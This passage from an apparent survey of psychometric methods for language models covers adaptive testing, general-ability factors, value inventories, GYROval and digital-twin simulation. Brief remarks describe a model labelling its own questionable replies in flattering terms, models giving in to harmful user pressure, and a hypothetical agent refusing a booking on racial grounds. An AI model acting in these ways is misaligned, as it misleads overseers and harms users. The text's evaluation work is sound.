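The gain depends on whether error is measured in ability or accuracy. A hundred random items gave a mean error of 0.240 in ability. When Li and colleagues converted the estimates back into accuracy, the errors were 0.020 for ATLAS and 0.024 for the random items. Someone who only wants the percentage correct therefore saves questions but gains little precision. The stated precision also looks optimistic on this benchmark. With a standard error of 0.1, normally distributed errors would average about 0.08,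 half of what Li and colleagues observed for ATLAS. Part of the excess may arise because they used different estimation methods for the short test and the whole bank.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the two-parameter model to follow six language models during pre-training, when ability changes fast and developers test often. They estimated the item properties from 102 other language models. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same capability. The table shows the average error in the predicted ranks.

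| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Scoring by ability brings most of the improvement in prediction. Adaptive selection improves prediction mainly when the test is short, and it also makes scores fluctuate much less from one stage of training to the next. The method, called Fluid Benchmarking, almost never picks mislabelled questions. A test of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and an adaptive one contained 0.01. Strong models often get a mislabelled question "wrong", so its discrimination is low and the method rarely selects it.

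An adaptive test can still run out of hard questions. Items that no model in the original sample solved all get the same difficulty estimate, because the data show only that they are very hard. A new model that is better than every model in the sample will quickly reach these items, and its score won't reflect whether it solved a slightly harder question or a far harder one. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item estimates regularly. In a related check, Li and colleagues estimated item parameters for a science benchmark from models released before May 2024 and then tested later models. The mean error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126.

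### One general ability or several

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this. In a typical battery of mental tests given to people, the first component, which is the single dimension that captures the most variation in scores, accounts for 40–60% of the variance. Several researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models' benchmark scores.

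Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found separate factors, including comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found a general factor alongside a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor. Krakauer found a very strong first component that was weaker in recent models.

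| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | tasks from HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite | several correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor, 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% |
| Krakauer, models with complete data | 19 | 5 | first component, 90% |
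| Krakauer, models since September 2024 | 4 | 4 | first component, 64% |

Much of the disagreement can come from the choice of models. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a model's overall level of progress, which has variance $V$ across models, and a part specific to that benchmark, with variance 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at $r = V/(V+1)$, and the first component of $k$ benchmarks accounts for a share of

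$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

A sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones might have $V = 9$, which gives a correlation of 0.90 and a share of 92% on five benchmarks. A sample of models from the same year might have $V = 1$, which gives a correlation of 0.50 and a share of 60%. The general factor appears smaller in the second sample, although nothing about how the models work has changed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* makes the related point that tests in general correlate when the difficulty of their items spreads the respondents out enough.

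Krakauer interprets the fall to 64% as a sign of specialisation, as newer models reason at length and use tools for some of the work. That may be right, but there are only four recent models, and they are also closer together in overall level. An analysis of four models can yield at most three components, so the first had to account for at least a third of the variance. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

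Whether a study reports a general ability also depends on its statistical method. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51, and a general factor one level higher could account for such correlations. Researchers can therefore describe much the same data as several related abilities or as one general ability with narrower ones below it.

A dominant component also does not show that models have a single mechanism for intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical *g*, which summarises correlations, from a psychological *g* that would cause them. Models learn from overlapping text, and their developers work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks, so the scores could rise together without any shared reasoning capacity. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "general achievement" because the scores seem to reflect acquired knowledge more than the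 ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

With theory-driven scales, the list of abilities doesn't depend on which models are in the sample. Because *General Scales* rates the tasks, a question's rating for, say, reasoning stays the same when new models appear. A model's level on a scale is then determined by how its success rate falls as tasks demand more of that ability. The scales can also represent how abilities combine, including whether one can make up for a lack of another. Someone who can't see a face clearly may recognise the person by voice, but a model that can't follow a word problem can't solve it by being good at arithmetic. However, someone has to define the scales and rate the tasks, and if two scales correlate highly, researchers will again have to ask whether they are distinct.

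### Too few models, too closely related

Psychologists developed these methods for large samples of people and tests of moderate length. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks have fewer respondents and far more items, and that model abilities may be skewed or fall into clusters.

In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the uncertainty in an item's difficulty and discrimination fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Running the same model again doesn't add to that number, but getting more information from each answer may help. They also scored models by the probability assigned to the correct option, and in one simulation adding 50 models scored this way improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 scored as right or wrong. Xu, Liu and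 colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, also use the length of a model's written reasoning, much as psychologists use response time. In their data on mathematics problems, more able models reasoned at greater length.

Xu and colleagues' method, like most, treats models as independent. Many are adapted from the same original, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of models. Takayama and Shimizu analysed over 6,500 model entries on MMLU. In one subject, their plot of ability against average score split into separate bands, one of which consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. If a sample includes many models from one family, items will be rated as discriminating partly because they separate that family from other models.

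The assumption that abilities are normally distributed may be less of a problem. Li and colleagues dropped the weakest models partly to come closer to meeting it, but human data often violate it too. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (Lee, 2026) examined 504 data sets and found skewed, heavy-tailed and occasionally many-peaked distributions. Allowing for the true shape usually changed reliability little as long as the item estimates stayed fixed. Re-estimating everything made a larger difference in some data sets, and we can't assume the difference would be small for a small, clustered sample of models.

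The two-parameter model also assumes that one ability explains the answers. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, this assumption looked reasonable for high-school psychology, where the first component accounted for 64% of the variance. In high-school mathematics it accounted for 21%, and 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. The mathematics items may draw on several skills, or they may have been so hard that most of these models were close to guessing. Stronger models could give a different result on the same questions. Hofmann and colleagues tried models with several abilities and got worse predictions, so assuming a single ability may work better in practice even where the assumption is not strictly true.

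Item response theory does not remove the effects of the testing procedure either. Takayama and Shimizu combined two leaderboards that had twenty-two models in common, and these models tended to get higher ability estimates on one than on the other. Much of the difference arose because one leaderboard recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, while the other recorded only whether the model's chosen answer was right.

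### What an answer key adds

These methods have measured ability better than personality inventories have measured traits, mainly because ability questions have an answer key. If the correct letters are balanced, a model that always picks A scores near chance, whereas on a personality scale a habit of agreeing can be mistaken for a trait. A key also lets researchers predict how a model will answer questions it hasn't yet seen and then count how many predictions were wrong. When strong models keep failing an item that weak ones pass, researchers can check whether the key is wrong.

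Scoring against an answer key gives a memorised solution the same point as a reasoned one. If many models have memorised the same items, those items may even look highly discriminating. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis of models' answers to individual questions to check whether a benchmark reflects the intended ability or something else, such as contamination or formatting. Outsiders can run that analysis only if developers publish the models' answers to each question, not just the total score.

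*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the method to questions about conduct. According to a summary of the paper, its data cover 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and 1–3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance. The same statistics can flag a model whose answers no longer fit its earlier record, which may mean that the developer has changed it without notice. But a safety benchmark's answer key depends on someone's judgment about which requests a model should refuse, and people disagree about that far more than about arithmetic.

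## Measuring values for ethical alignment

There is no answer key for which values a model should have. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should I report my colleague's underperformance to my manager?" The model's *stated* values are those it endorses when asked directly, for instance when it rates the importance of loyalty. Its *displayed* values are the considerations that shape its advice to this user. Its *normative* values are the ones it ought to act on, and testers cannot discover those by measuring the model. A model could rate loyalty highly and still advise the user to report the colleague, and neither response would show whether the advice was right.

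People who use value tests to check alignment often reason that a model's value profile resembles people's, so the model is ethically aligned. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The questionnaire captures the values the model displays in use.
2. The people in the comparison are the right standard.
3. A similar average profile means similar conduct in hard cases.

### Two inventories written for people

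The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as beliefs about desirable goals or conduct that hold across situations. His 1992 theory arranges ten values in a circle.

| Part of the circle | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition |
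| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism |

Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. People who care a lot about achievement tend to care about power too, and less about benevolence.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 40 people in a sentence or two each. One portrait, for self-direction, begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. The scorer then usually subtracts the respondent's average over all the portraits from their score on each value. Someone who averages 4.0 overall, 5.2 on benevolence and 2.5 on power gets +1.2 for benevolence and −1.5 for power. The results therefore measure the respondent's priorities among values, and a uniform habit of giving high ratings cancels out.

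The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. A sample item is "It can never be right to kill a human being." As on a personality test, a high score is neither good nor bad in itself.

### Turning statements into requests for advice

Both inventories collect stated values. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ValueBench*, tried to get closer to displayed ones by rewriting questionnaire items as questions that a user might ask. They gathered 44 inventories covering 453 values and scored each model in four steps:

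1. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites an item as a yes-or-no request for advice, worded so that "yes" means agreement with the item. A statement about the importance of time for home life becomes "Should I have sufficient time for my personal or home life?"
2. The tested model answers in its own words, using no more than 50 of them.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rates how far the answer leans towards "yes", from 0 to 10.
4. The tester reverse-scores the items that oppose a value, then averages the ratings for each value.

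To check the third step, the researchers took 100 pairs of answers in which both answers addressed the same question but GPT-4 Turbo had rated them differently. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about which answer leaned further towards "yes" in 80% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

On the items from Schwartz's questionnaire, all six models scored high on security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism, and much lower on power. They differed more on hedonism and decisiveness. Developers have long since replaced these models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2.

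Rewriting an item as a question can change what it measures. A person who rates "I dislike unpredictable situations" is describing their own feelings, while a model that answers "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?" is advising the user on what to feel. Ren and colleagues conclude from low scores on such items that the models accept uncertainty, but a model that answers "no" may be reassuring an anxious user. Other questions have only one sensible answer. For example, hardly any adviser would tell someone to have no time at home. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the questions, answered them as one of the six models tested, and graded the answers.

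Still, users receive the model's advice, so a developer can act on these results without determining what the model "really" values. If a chatbot nearly always recommends security over adventure, the developer can decide whether its advice should be more balanced.

### Low scores and biased behaviour

In a study described earlier, models' answers to values questionnaires agreed only weakly with their likely replies to real queries. Didenko and colleagues cite even weaker agreement in STONIC, a value benchmark by Chetvergov and colleagues. The median within-model rank correlation between answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and free-text responses to situations was 0.04, although this is based on only 14 cases.

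In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested the first premise on attributes where a mistake could do real harm. They gave 17 models three established scales and paired each with an everyday task.

| Attribute | Scale | Typical content | Task | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." | write reference letters for men and women | differences in gender-stereotyped words |
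| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder | recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | differences in how well off the neighbourhoods are |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | it is never right to kill | advise on everyday dilemmas | whether the advice affirms each moral foundation |

Reliability was mixed. When the researchers reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as consistently as a sample of 150 Americans did. But Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items when they reversed the order of the answer options, which should not affect the answers.

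The scales correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47), and those that endorsed fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant on the usual two-sided test, so these figures are only suggestive. The correlation between sexism and racism could also come from a general tendency to reject offensive statements rather than from any underlying attitude.

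The scores did not match what the models did in the tasks. Correlations between scales and tasks were negative or weakly positive. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models with lower scores on those scales tended to behave in a more biased way. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women used many words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can count against women in hiring. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on racism but recommend more unequal neighbourhoods.

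Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also used only one task per attribute, and counting words like "warm" is quite different from asking whether women want to control men, so a different task might have matched the scale better. In people, however, higher sexism scores go with fewer recommendations of women for management. That link to behaviour helped to justify using the scale, and it was missing in these models. In that sense, none of the three scales transferred to them.

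A developer therefore can't use a low racism score to approve a housing assistant. The developer can test the assistant on the task itself, by comparing its recommendations for Black and white users with otherwise identical profiles. If the recommendations differ, the assistant has a fault to fix before release.

### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined the values Claude displayed in conversations with users, without giving it a test. The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies required interpretation more than facts. About 91% of the conversations in the sample were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

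*Values in the Wild* defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't match their role and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the reply displays "personal agency". To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the values, and the software removed any that appeared in only one or a few conversations. In a validation sample, human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time.

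This produced 3,307 differently named values, which the researchers grouped as practical, epistemic, social, protective or personal. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). All of Schwartz's values had some equivalent in the list, but few human inventories include epistemic values such as logical coherence, so a developer who used only Schwartz's questionnaire would miss much of what guides an assistant's replies.

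To find out which values depend on the task, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value occurred in a task, $O$, with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated, $E$:

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1 - p)(1 - q)}}.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 conversations display "healthy boundaries" and 1,000 are about relationships. If the two were unrelated, one would expect 20 conversations to fit both descriptions. If there are 80, the residual is $60/\sqrt{20 \times 0.98 \times 0.9} \approx 14.3$, far more than chance would produce. In the real data, "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude also tended to mirror users, responding to "authenticity" with "authenticity", but it responded to "deception" with "honesty". It strongly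 resisted the user in 3.0% of conversations.

This is the most direct evidence here of what users encounter, but a label like "helpfulness" doesn't show whether the help was good. Claude also identified the values in its own replies, and a model may describe a questionable reply in the flattering terms its training favours. The human check only partly addresses this problem, since a reviewer can accept "professionalism" as a fair label for a reply with a more serious fault.

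A developer can use the findings to decide which situations to test, and rare values can be especially useful for this. Some undesirable ones in the list pointed to possible jailbreaks, which Huang and colleagues reported to the company's safety teams.

### A list of values built from models' own text

Instead of fitting models into Schwartz's ten values, researchers can derive a list from what models write. Psychologists have long done something similar for people, on the theory that important differences between people end up as words in their language. They collect value words from dictionaries, ask people to rate them, and look for groups. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, automated the procedure:

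1. One language model breaks a large collection of model-written text into short value-laden statements.
2. Another names the values behind each statement and counts how often each value occurs.
3. The software removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent name.
4. A third model scores the values in free-text answers from 693 "subjects", which are 33 models, each under 21 prompts that steer its values.
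5. Principal component analysis finds groups of values that rise and fall together.

Five factors emerged after the researchers dropped some values that made the pattern less clear or the scales less reliable.

| Factor | Values with the highest loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
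| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.72 |

They compared these factors with two versions of Schwartz's theory, one with his four broad groups and one with all ten values. One comparison was how well each system predicted which of two models is safer. A simple linear formula turns a model's value scores into a safety score $s$, and the predicted chance that model $i$ is safer than model $j$ is

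$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

| Measure | Five new factors | Schwartz, four groups | Schwartz, ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| RMSEA, another index of fit (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Safer model identified | 87% | 81% | 74% |

The new factors do better on two of the three measures, but the comparison favours them. Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the data and tested them on the other half. They did not give the models Schwartz's own items. Software assigned the newly extracted values to his categories by similarity of meaning, which may partly explain his system's poor fit. All three systems are also far below the usual CFI threshold of 0.95, and most of the 693 subjects differ because of the prompts they received.

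Two things weaken the safety result. The accuracies vary widely (87 ± 9 against 81 ± 15), and the value scores came from the models' responses to prompts from the safety benchmark, so a model that helps with a dangerous request is likely to score as both less responsible and less safe. The factors may still be useful for monitoring. Higher social responsibility, rule-following and rationality went with greater safety, so if these scores fall in a new version, the developer has a reason to run more safety tests.

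### Whose values set the standard

The second premise is easiest to examine with cultural values, because populations openly disagree about them. GYROval, the benchmark that Didenko and colleagues published in September 2026, uses two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality. Each scenario offers two legitimate actions. In an invented example, a son wants to leave the family business for art school, and the model must advise him either to follow his own wishes or to respect his parents'. The score is the share of answers on the secular or emancipative side.

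The 224 scenarios cover every combination of seven topics, eight narrower values and four roles. The model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf, or judges what another person did. To find out whether 20 models keep their order from one role to the next, the researchers used Kendall's $W$. For $m$ rankings of $n$ models without ties,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)},$$

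where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give $1/m$ on average, or 0.25 for four roles.

Across the roles, $W$ was 0.74 for emancipative values and 0.51 for secular ones. Both are well above chance, but 0.51 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35 between the rankings in each pair of roles. Even a perfectly stable ranking would reach only about 0.56, because each role has its own scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role for both sets of values, while T-Lite moved from 19th to 4th for emancipative values. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to identify models at the extremes, but should ignore small differences in the middle.

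The order of the options may also affect the scores, because it was the same in every run. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automated check of the wording could identify it. A model that favours second options would therefore look more secular and emancipative than it is. The researchers report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have details such as its size.

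GYROval cannot show that a model matches, say, Russian or Swedish values, because no people have taken it and its scores are not in the same units as the survey's scores for countries. Didenko and colleagues write that governments increasingly want that kind of match, because a model fluent in the local language may still give advice based on foreign norms.

Even a perfect match would leave the normative question open. In the middle of the twentieth century, most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, and many states banned it until the Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1967. Suppose that a survey from that time asked people to rate such marriages from 1 (wrong) to 5 (acceptable), and that 90% answered 1 and 10% answered 5. The average is

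$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4.$$

A model that also scored 1.4 would have matched the population exactly, and it would probably have advised an engaged couple to separate. The couples the bans harmed most were too few to change the average much. Comparing the model with today's Americans gives a better answer on this question, but only because opinion has changed, and some of today's majority views may be just as unjust.

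Someone has to choose the ethical standard, and a public survey has more democratic legitimacy than a technology company. That is a good reason to follow local opinion on customs, such as how long to mourn or how to address an elder, but a much weaker one when the majority's view denies other people their rights. A developer can adapt to local custom while setting fixed limits on discrimination, and can publish those limits so that others can challenge them.

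Using human preferences in training doesn't avoid the choice either. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues took pairs of replies in which people had preferred one to the other. They searched for the set of value scores closest to the preferred replies and furthest from the rejected ones, then trained a model towards that target. With their longer list of values in place of Schwartz's ten, the harmlessness score rose from −1.40 to −1.26 and the helpfulness score from 2.13 to 2.16. They acknowledge that the method assumes a single consistent target. If the people who compared the replies disagreed, the disagreement isn't visible in the target, and whoever selected those people has in effect chosen the standard.

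### Equal averages, different conduct

The third premise can fail even if the questionnaire works and the population is right. A-vibe and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same overall average in GYROval, but with different patterns of answers. The figures below are the share of answers in which the model chose the second option, which usually stands for the secular or emancipative side.

| Model | Advising | Acting as an agent | Choosing for someone | Judging someone | Average |
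|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-vibe | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Llama is more emancipative or secular than the other model when it gives advice, but less so when it acts. Across all 20 models, the average score was 0.80 for judging other people's behaviour and 0.57 for acting as an agent. A company that tests a model on its opinions and then lets it book, buy or send things for users has tested it in the wrong role. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed little between roles, so sensitivity to role is worth measuring for each model.

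An average can also hide opposing choices within one role. In earlier work by Didenko and colleagues, YandexGPT and GigaChat chose clearly individualist actions in some scenarios and clearly collectivist ones in others, so their averages made them look moderate.

Hard cases are also rare, so they barely affect an average. Two models could display the same values in 97% of conversations and differ only in the other 3%, where a user presses for something harmful and one model always resists while the other always gives in. Their overall frequencies of "harm prevention" would differ by three percentage points, about the same as the gap between transparency and thoroughness in Claude's conversations.

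A developer who wants evidence about such cases has to write them down, decide beforehand which answers are unacceptable and why, and test the model on them in every role the product will have. For the engaged couple, that means asking the model for advice about the marriage and also asking it to book their wedding venue as an agent. A single refusal to book because of the couple's race would be a serious failure, even if the model's average score were high.

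## Simulating people with language models

Most of the tests so far describe the model that takes them. Researchers also give models questionnaires to find out how people would answer, and a small change in the prompt can switch a model from one task to the other. For instance, Plisiecki and colleagues asked for answers "as yourself" in one prompt and for a typical human's answers in another.

The two tasks call for different evidence. Nobody has an independent record of a model's own extraversion, but anyone can check a simulated answer by asking real people the same question. (Simulated respondents appeared earlier as a means of validating a test. Here their answers are what the researcher wants.)

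### What a simulation can get right

Simulated answers can match human ones at five levels.

| Level | What the researcher compares | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | the average answer of real and simulated groups | difference in means |
| Spread | how much respondents disagree | ratio of standard deviations |
| Relations between items | which answers go together, and how strongly | correlations, factor loadings |
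| Experimental effects | how far a change of wording or situation shifts the answers | difference between conditions |
| Individuals | each person and the simulation of that person | correlation across people |

A model that succeeds at one level may fail at another. Suppose five employees rate their trust in their employer from 1 to 5, and two models simulate them.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eva | Average | Standard deviation |
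|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Model B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both models get the average exactly right. Model A's answers don't vary, so a manager who relied on it would never learn that Ana distrusts the company. Model B has the right spread but assigns the answers to the wrong people, and its correlation with the real answers is zero.

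A common measure of accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between real and simulated answers, with that distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. Model A, in which everyone gives the same answer, scores 0.70, while model B scores 0.60. Model A scores higher because an answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from the real one. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem when models predicted people's Big Five answers from text those people had written. Average error was often low, but many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default guess. GPT-4 gave the most convincing individual predictions, but only for some traits.

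### From silicon samples to Centaur

Argyle and colleagues popularised the idea in *Out of One, Many* (2023), which gave GPT-3 short demographic descriptions of Americans and compared its answers with survey data. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples" and used *algorithmic fidelity* to mean how closely a model reproduces the patterns of attitudes found in different human groups. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, GPT-3 got the direction of several political differences between groups right. This is a fairly loose match in group averages.

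A few demographic facts capture little about a person, so later projects built *digital twins*, each based on extensive data about one real person. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The twins scored 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. This score is the share of a person's answers that the twin matched, divided by the share that the person repeated two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and their twin matches 68%, the twin scores 68/80, or 85%.

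*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from the same project. Twins built from interviews and surveys scored 86%, while twins built from demographics alone scored 74%, so most of the score did not depend on the interview. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how far the interviews already covered the test questions.

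In 2025, Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a Llama model they had trained further on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. They tested it by measuring how much probability it gave to the choices people made, both for new participants and for whole experiments left out of training. They claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They also report that its internal activations predict brain scans better than the original Llama model's do, and they present Centaur as a step towards a unified model of human cognition.

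Critics mostly attack this last claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The same method could fit data from almost any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce identical outputs, so comparing outputs can't tell them apart. Centaur's developers would need to defend functionalism, roughly the view that whatever does the job of a mental process counts as one, but the critics say they assume it.

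Both objections are sound against a theory of how people think, but they matter much less to someone who only wants to predict what people will choose. That person should be more worried that when Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. The cause may be the older Llama model that Centaur is based on, the format of the questions, or how much the new tasks differ from those in Psych-101.

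### Digital twins and their human counterparts

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test of digital twins so far. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and spending. They invited these people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, and had GPT-4.1 answer the same questions while acting as each person's twin. The twin's prompt contained all of the person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters.

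They also ran versions that knew less about the person, and a version that picked answers at random.

| What the prompt contains | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is unimpressive because random answers reach 0.629, and 14 demographic facts do practically as well as 500 answers. The correlation is a better measure of how well individuals are predicted, and the extra answers did raise it. But a correlation of 0.20 is still too weak to show reliably which of two people scores higher.

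Variation collapsed much as it did for model A. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is the full range of answers, the twins given full information were on average 0.132 away from the demographic versions, 0.175 from the versions given no information about the person, and 0.252 from the people they were supposed to represent. The twins' averages were also off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues point out that asking ten people would give about the same expected error. Simulating more twins wouldn't reduce the error, because it comes from the model, not the sample size.

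In the study that also examined measurement invariance, Zhang and Ma tested newer models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks and got similar figures. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations across people on a single item were below 0.30. For about half the tasks, these correlations were no better than chance. Correlations within a person, across that person's answers to many items, were much higher, but they are easy to misread. If nearly everyone agrees with "I try to be polite" and rejects "I enjoy hurting people", a completely generic respondent will correlate well with almost anyone. Park and colleagues calculated their correlations within each person, which is one reason they look so much higher than those of Peng and colleagues.

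The twins also reason better than the people they simulate. In one task in the dataset, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, and their estimates shift towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a vaccination scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Of 16 experimental effects found in the human sample, Gemma 4 31B reproduced five, and DeepSeek V4-Flash, the best of the group, reproduced eleven.

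Some simulations may appear to succeed because the model is recalling published results. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, in which people tend to stay with the option already selected. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not at all in a new one. A researcher who checks a simulation only against famous experiments is therefore likely to overestimate its accuracy.

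Stronger models have not clearly removed these problems. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any configuration was 0.232, with GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. In 2026 the Pew Research Center tested Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary opinion polling. The model received a profile of each member of the centre's panel and answered three surveys from January to April 2026 in that person's place (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The largest comparison used 6,700 people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. These distortions can occur together if a model bases its answers mainly on a few group labels, because simulated people who share those labels will then agree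 too much with one another and differ too much from everyone else.

### Relations between answers

A researcher developing a personality questionnaire may not be interested in individuals, and first needs to know whether the items group into the expected traits. In four preregistered studies, *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* compared simulated data with nationally representative human samples and found that the simulations reliably recovered the factor structure. It recommends simulations for early piloting but not for measuring individuals.

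*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) summarises two earlier tests with more mixed results. Simulated answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire produced a clear factor structure. A larger study, using the BFI-2 and the 100-item HEXACO, compared answers from 1,559 people with those from about 300 simulated respondents for each model and prompting method. Llama 3 came closer to the human factor loadings and correlations between traits than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did.

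Models probably do best at this because they can tell from the wording alone that "is talkative" and "is outgoing" belong together. It is harder to infer how strongly such items correlate in a real population, and simulations tend to make people too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several examples. Simulated philosophers' views on different questions correlated more strongly than real philosophers' views do, and neither persona prompts nor extra training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. This is a problem for test developers because excessive consistency raises Cronbach's alpha, so a weak questionnaire could look reliable in simulation and then fail with people.

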